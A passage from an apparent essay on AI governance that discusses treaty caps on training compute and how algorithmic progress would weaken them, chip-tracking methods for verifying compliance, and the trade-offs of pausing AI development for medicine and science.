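| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $1.1 million | 1,100 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^23 | $13,000 | 40 |
| 9 | 5 × 10^21 | $140 | 1 or 2 |

The last row is not a forecast, since algorithms can't keep improving at this rate forever. But even the second row is a serious problem, because a treaty that began by monitoring a few giant data centres would have to monitor thousands of companies and universities within three years.

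Governments could respond by lowering the cap, but they would have to cut it by two-thirds each year to keep up. A cap that began at 10^26 would reach 10^24 in a little over four years, low enough to start affecting other fields. The company EvolutionaryScale used about that much computing in 2024 to train ESM3, a model that designs proteins. Unless biologists' methods also became more efficient, the treaty would need exemptions for models like this, and inspectors would again have to judge what each model was for.

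A cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that would weaken it over time. Gundlach and colleagues attributed 88% of the algorithmic gains they could reconstruct to changes that help only as training runs grow. If only the other 12% continued under a cap, algorithms would improve by 14% a year instead of threefold, and the computing needed for the same performance would take 25 years to fall 27-fold, rather than three. AI would then progress at 5% of its present pace.

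The truth probably lies well between these cases. Better training data doesn't obviously require larger training runs, and developers could distil existing models. AI has also become good at choosing worthwhile small experiments. Under a cap on training, companies could still get better answers by using more computing power on each question when they run existing models.

Some advocates would restrict AI research directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and restrict research that could make the cap ineffective. A government can persuade journals and companies not to publish such research, but it can't easily tell whether a small group is doing it. The restrictions could also hamper statistics and engineering, which use much of the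 same mathematics.

### Checking that countries comply

Any cap depends on countries being able to check on one another. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking AI chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Future chips could be designed so that inspectors can locate them by timing their replies to servers around the world.

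Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. A data centre could record its work, and inspectors could check the record by repeating part of the work on computers both countries trusted. The data centre would pass if the chip time left unexplained was too little for a forbidden training run.

One of their ideas would be especially useful for slowing AI without taking it away from the people who use it. Inspectors could let small groups of chips, perhaps 128 at a time, communicate freely among themselves but give each group a very slow connection to the outside. When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange corrections to its parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, each exchange can run to terabytes, while a thousand-word answer takes up only a few kilobytes. The groups could therefore still run existing models for doctors and engineers, but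 could not easily join up for a large training run.

Scher and Thiergart think countries could verify many agreements quite soon if they were willing to admit inspectors, but that most technical methods of verification need years of development. They also expect cheating to become easier as algorithms improve and developers learn to spread training over many sites. Verification is already a problem for export controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the American rules assume officials can follow a chip after its sale and detect its diversion through other countries, but provide no way to do either.

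### What a pause would cost other fields

Even people who want to slow AI often think that delay would postpone large benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for example, Amodei writes that he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. One defender of faster development would accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay if it cut the risk by only one point.

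Arithmetic supports the first judgement even if we count only people alive today. A ten-point cut in the risk of killing eight billion people saves 800 million lives on average, while about 60 million people die from all causes in a year. The second judgement is less clear. A one-point cut saves 80 million lives on average, and about 600 million people die in a decade. If AI could have prevented more than 13% of those deaths, the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

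Stopping a technology can also leave people with something worse. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of the campaign against nuclear power, which led to more coal use because it did not reduce demand for electricity. The post argues that existing AI would keep producing misinformation and displacing workers during a pause, without the extra wealth that might have helped pay for the damage. It concludes that a pause has risks, not that it would be wrong.

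These arguments are strongest against a pause that would block all of AI's benefits to other fields. Supporters of a narrow pause reply that specialised tools such as AlphaFold could supply much of the benefit. One supporter guesses that a company could make a model 10 to 100 times better at biology by devoting all of a frontier model's computing and data to that subject. Nobody has tried this at full scale. Such a model might also help someone design a virus, so it would need its own restrictions.

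The defender of faster development thinks specialised tools would achieve much less than general ones. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they also needed other industries, such as one that could liquefy helium in large amounts. Curing ageing may take better factories, logistics and hospitals as well as better biology. On this view, AI is both useful and dangerous because it could do almost any job.

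Jones's model of research, in which AI helps most by taking over many different tasks, supports the same conclusion. A chemist with a tool that predicts protein shapes perfectly must still read the literature, plan experiments and write up the results for a regulator. However, existing general models can already help with much of that work, and most companies and laboratories are still learning to use them. A pause that kept these models available and allowed new specialised ones might slow medicine and materials science only a little for the first few years. It would slow mathematics more, because mathematics has relied on the newest general models.
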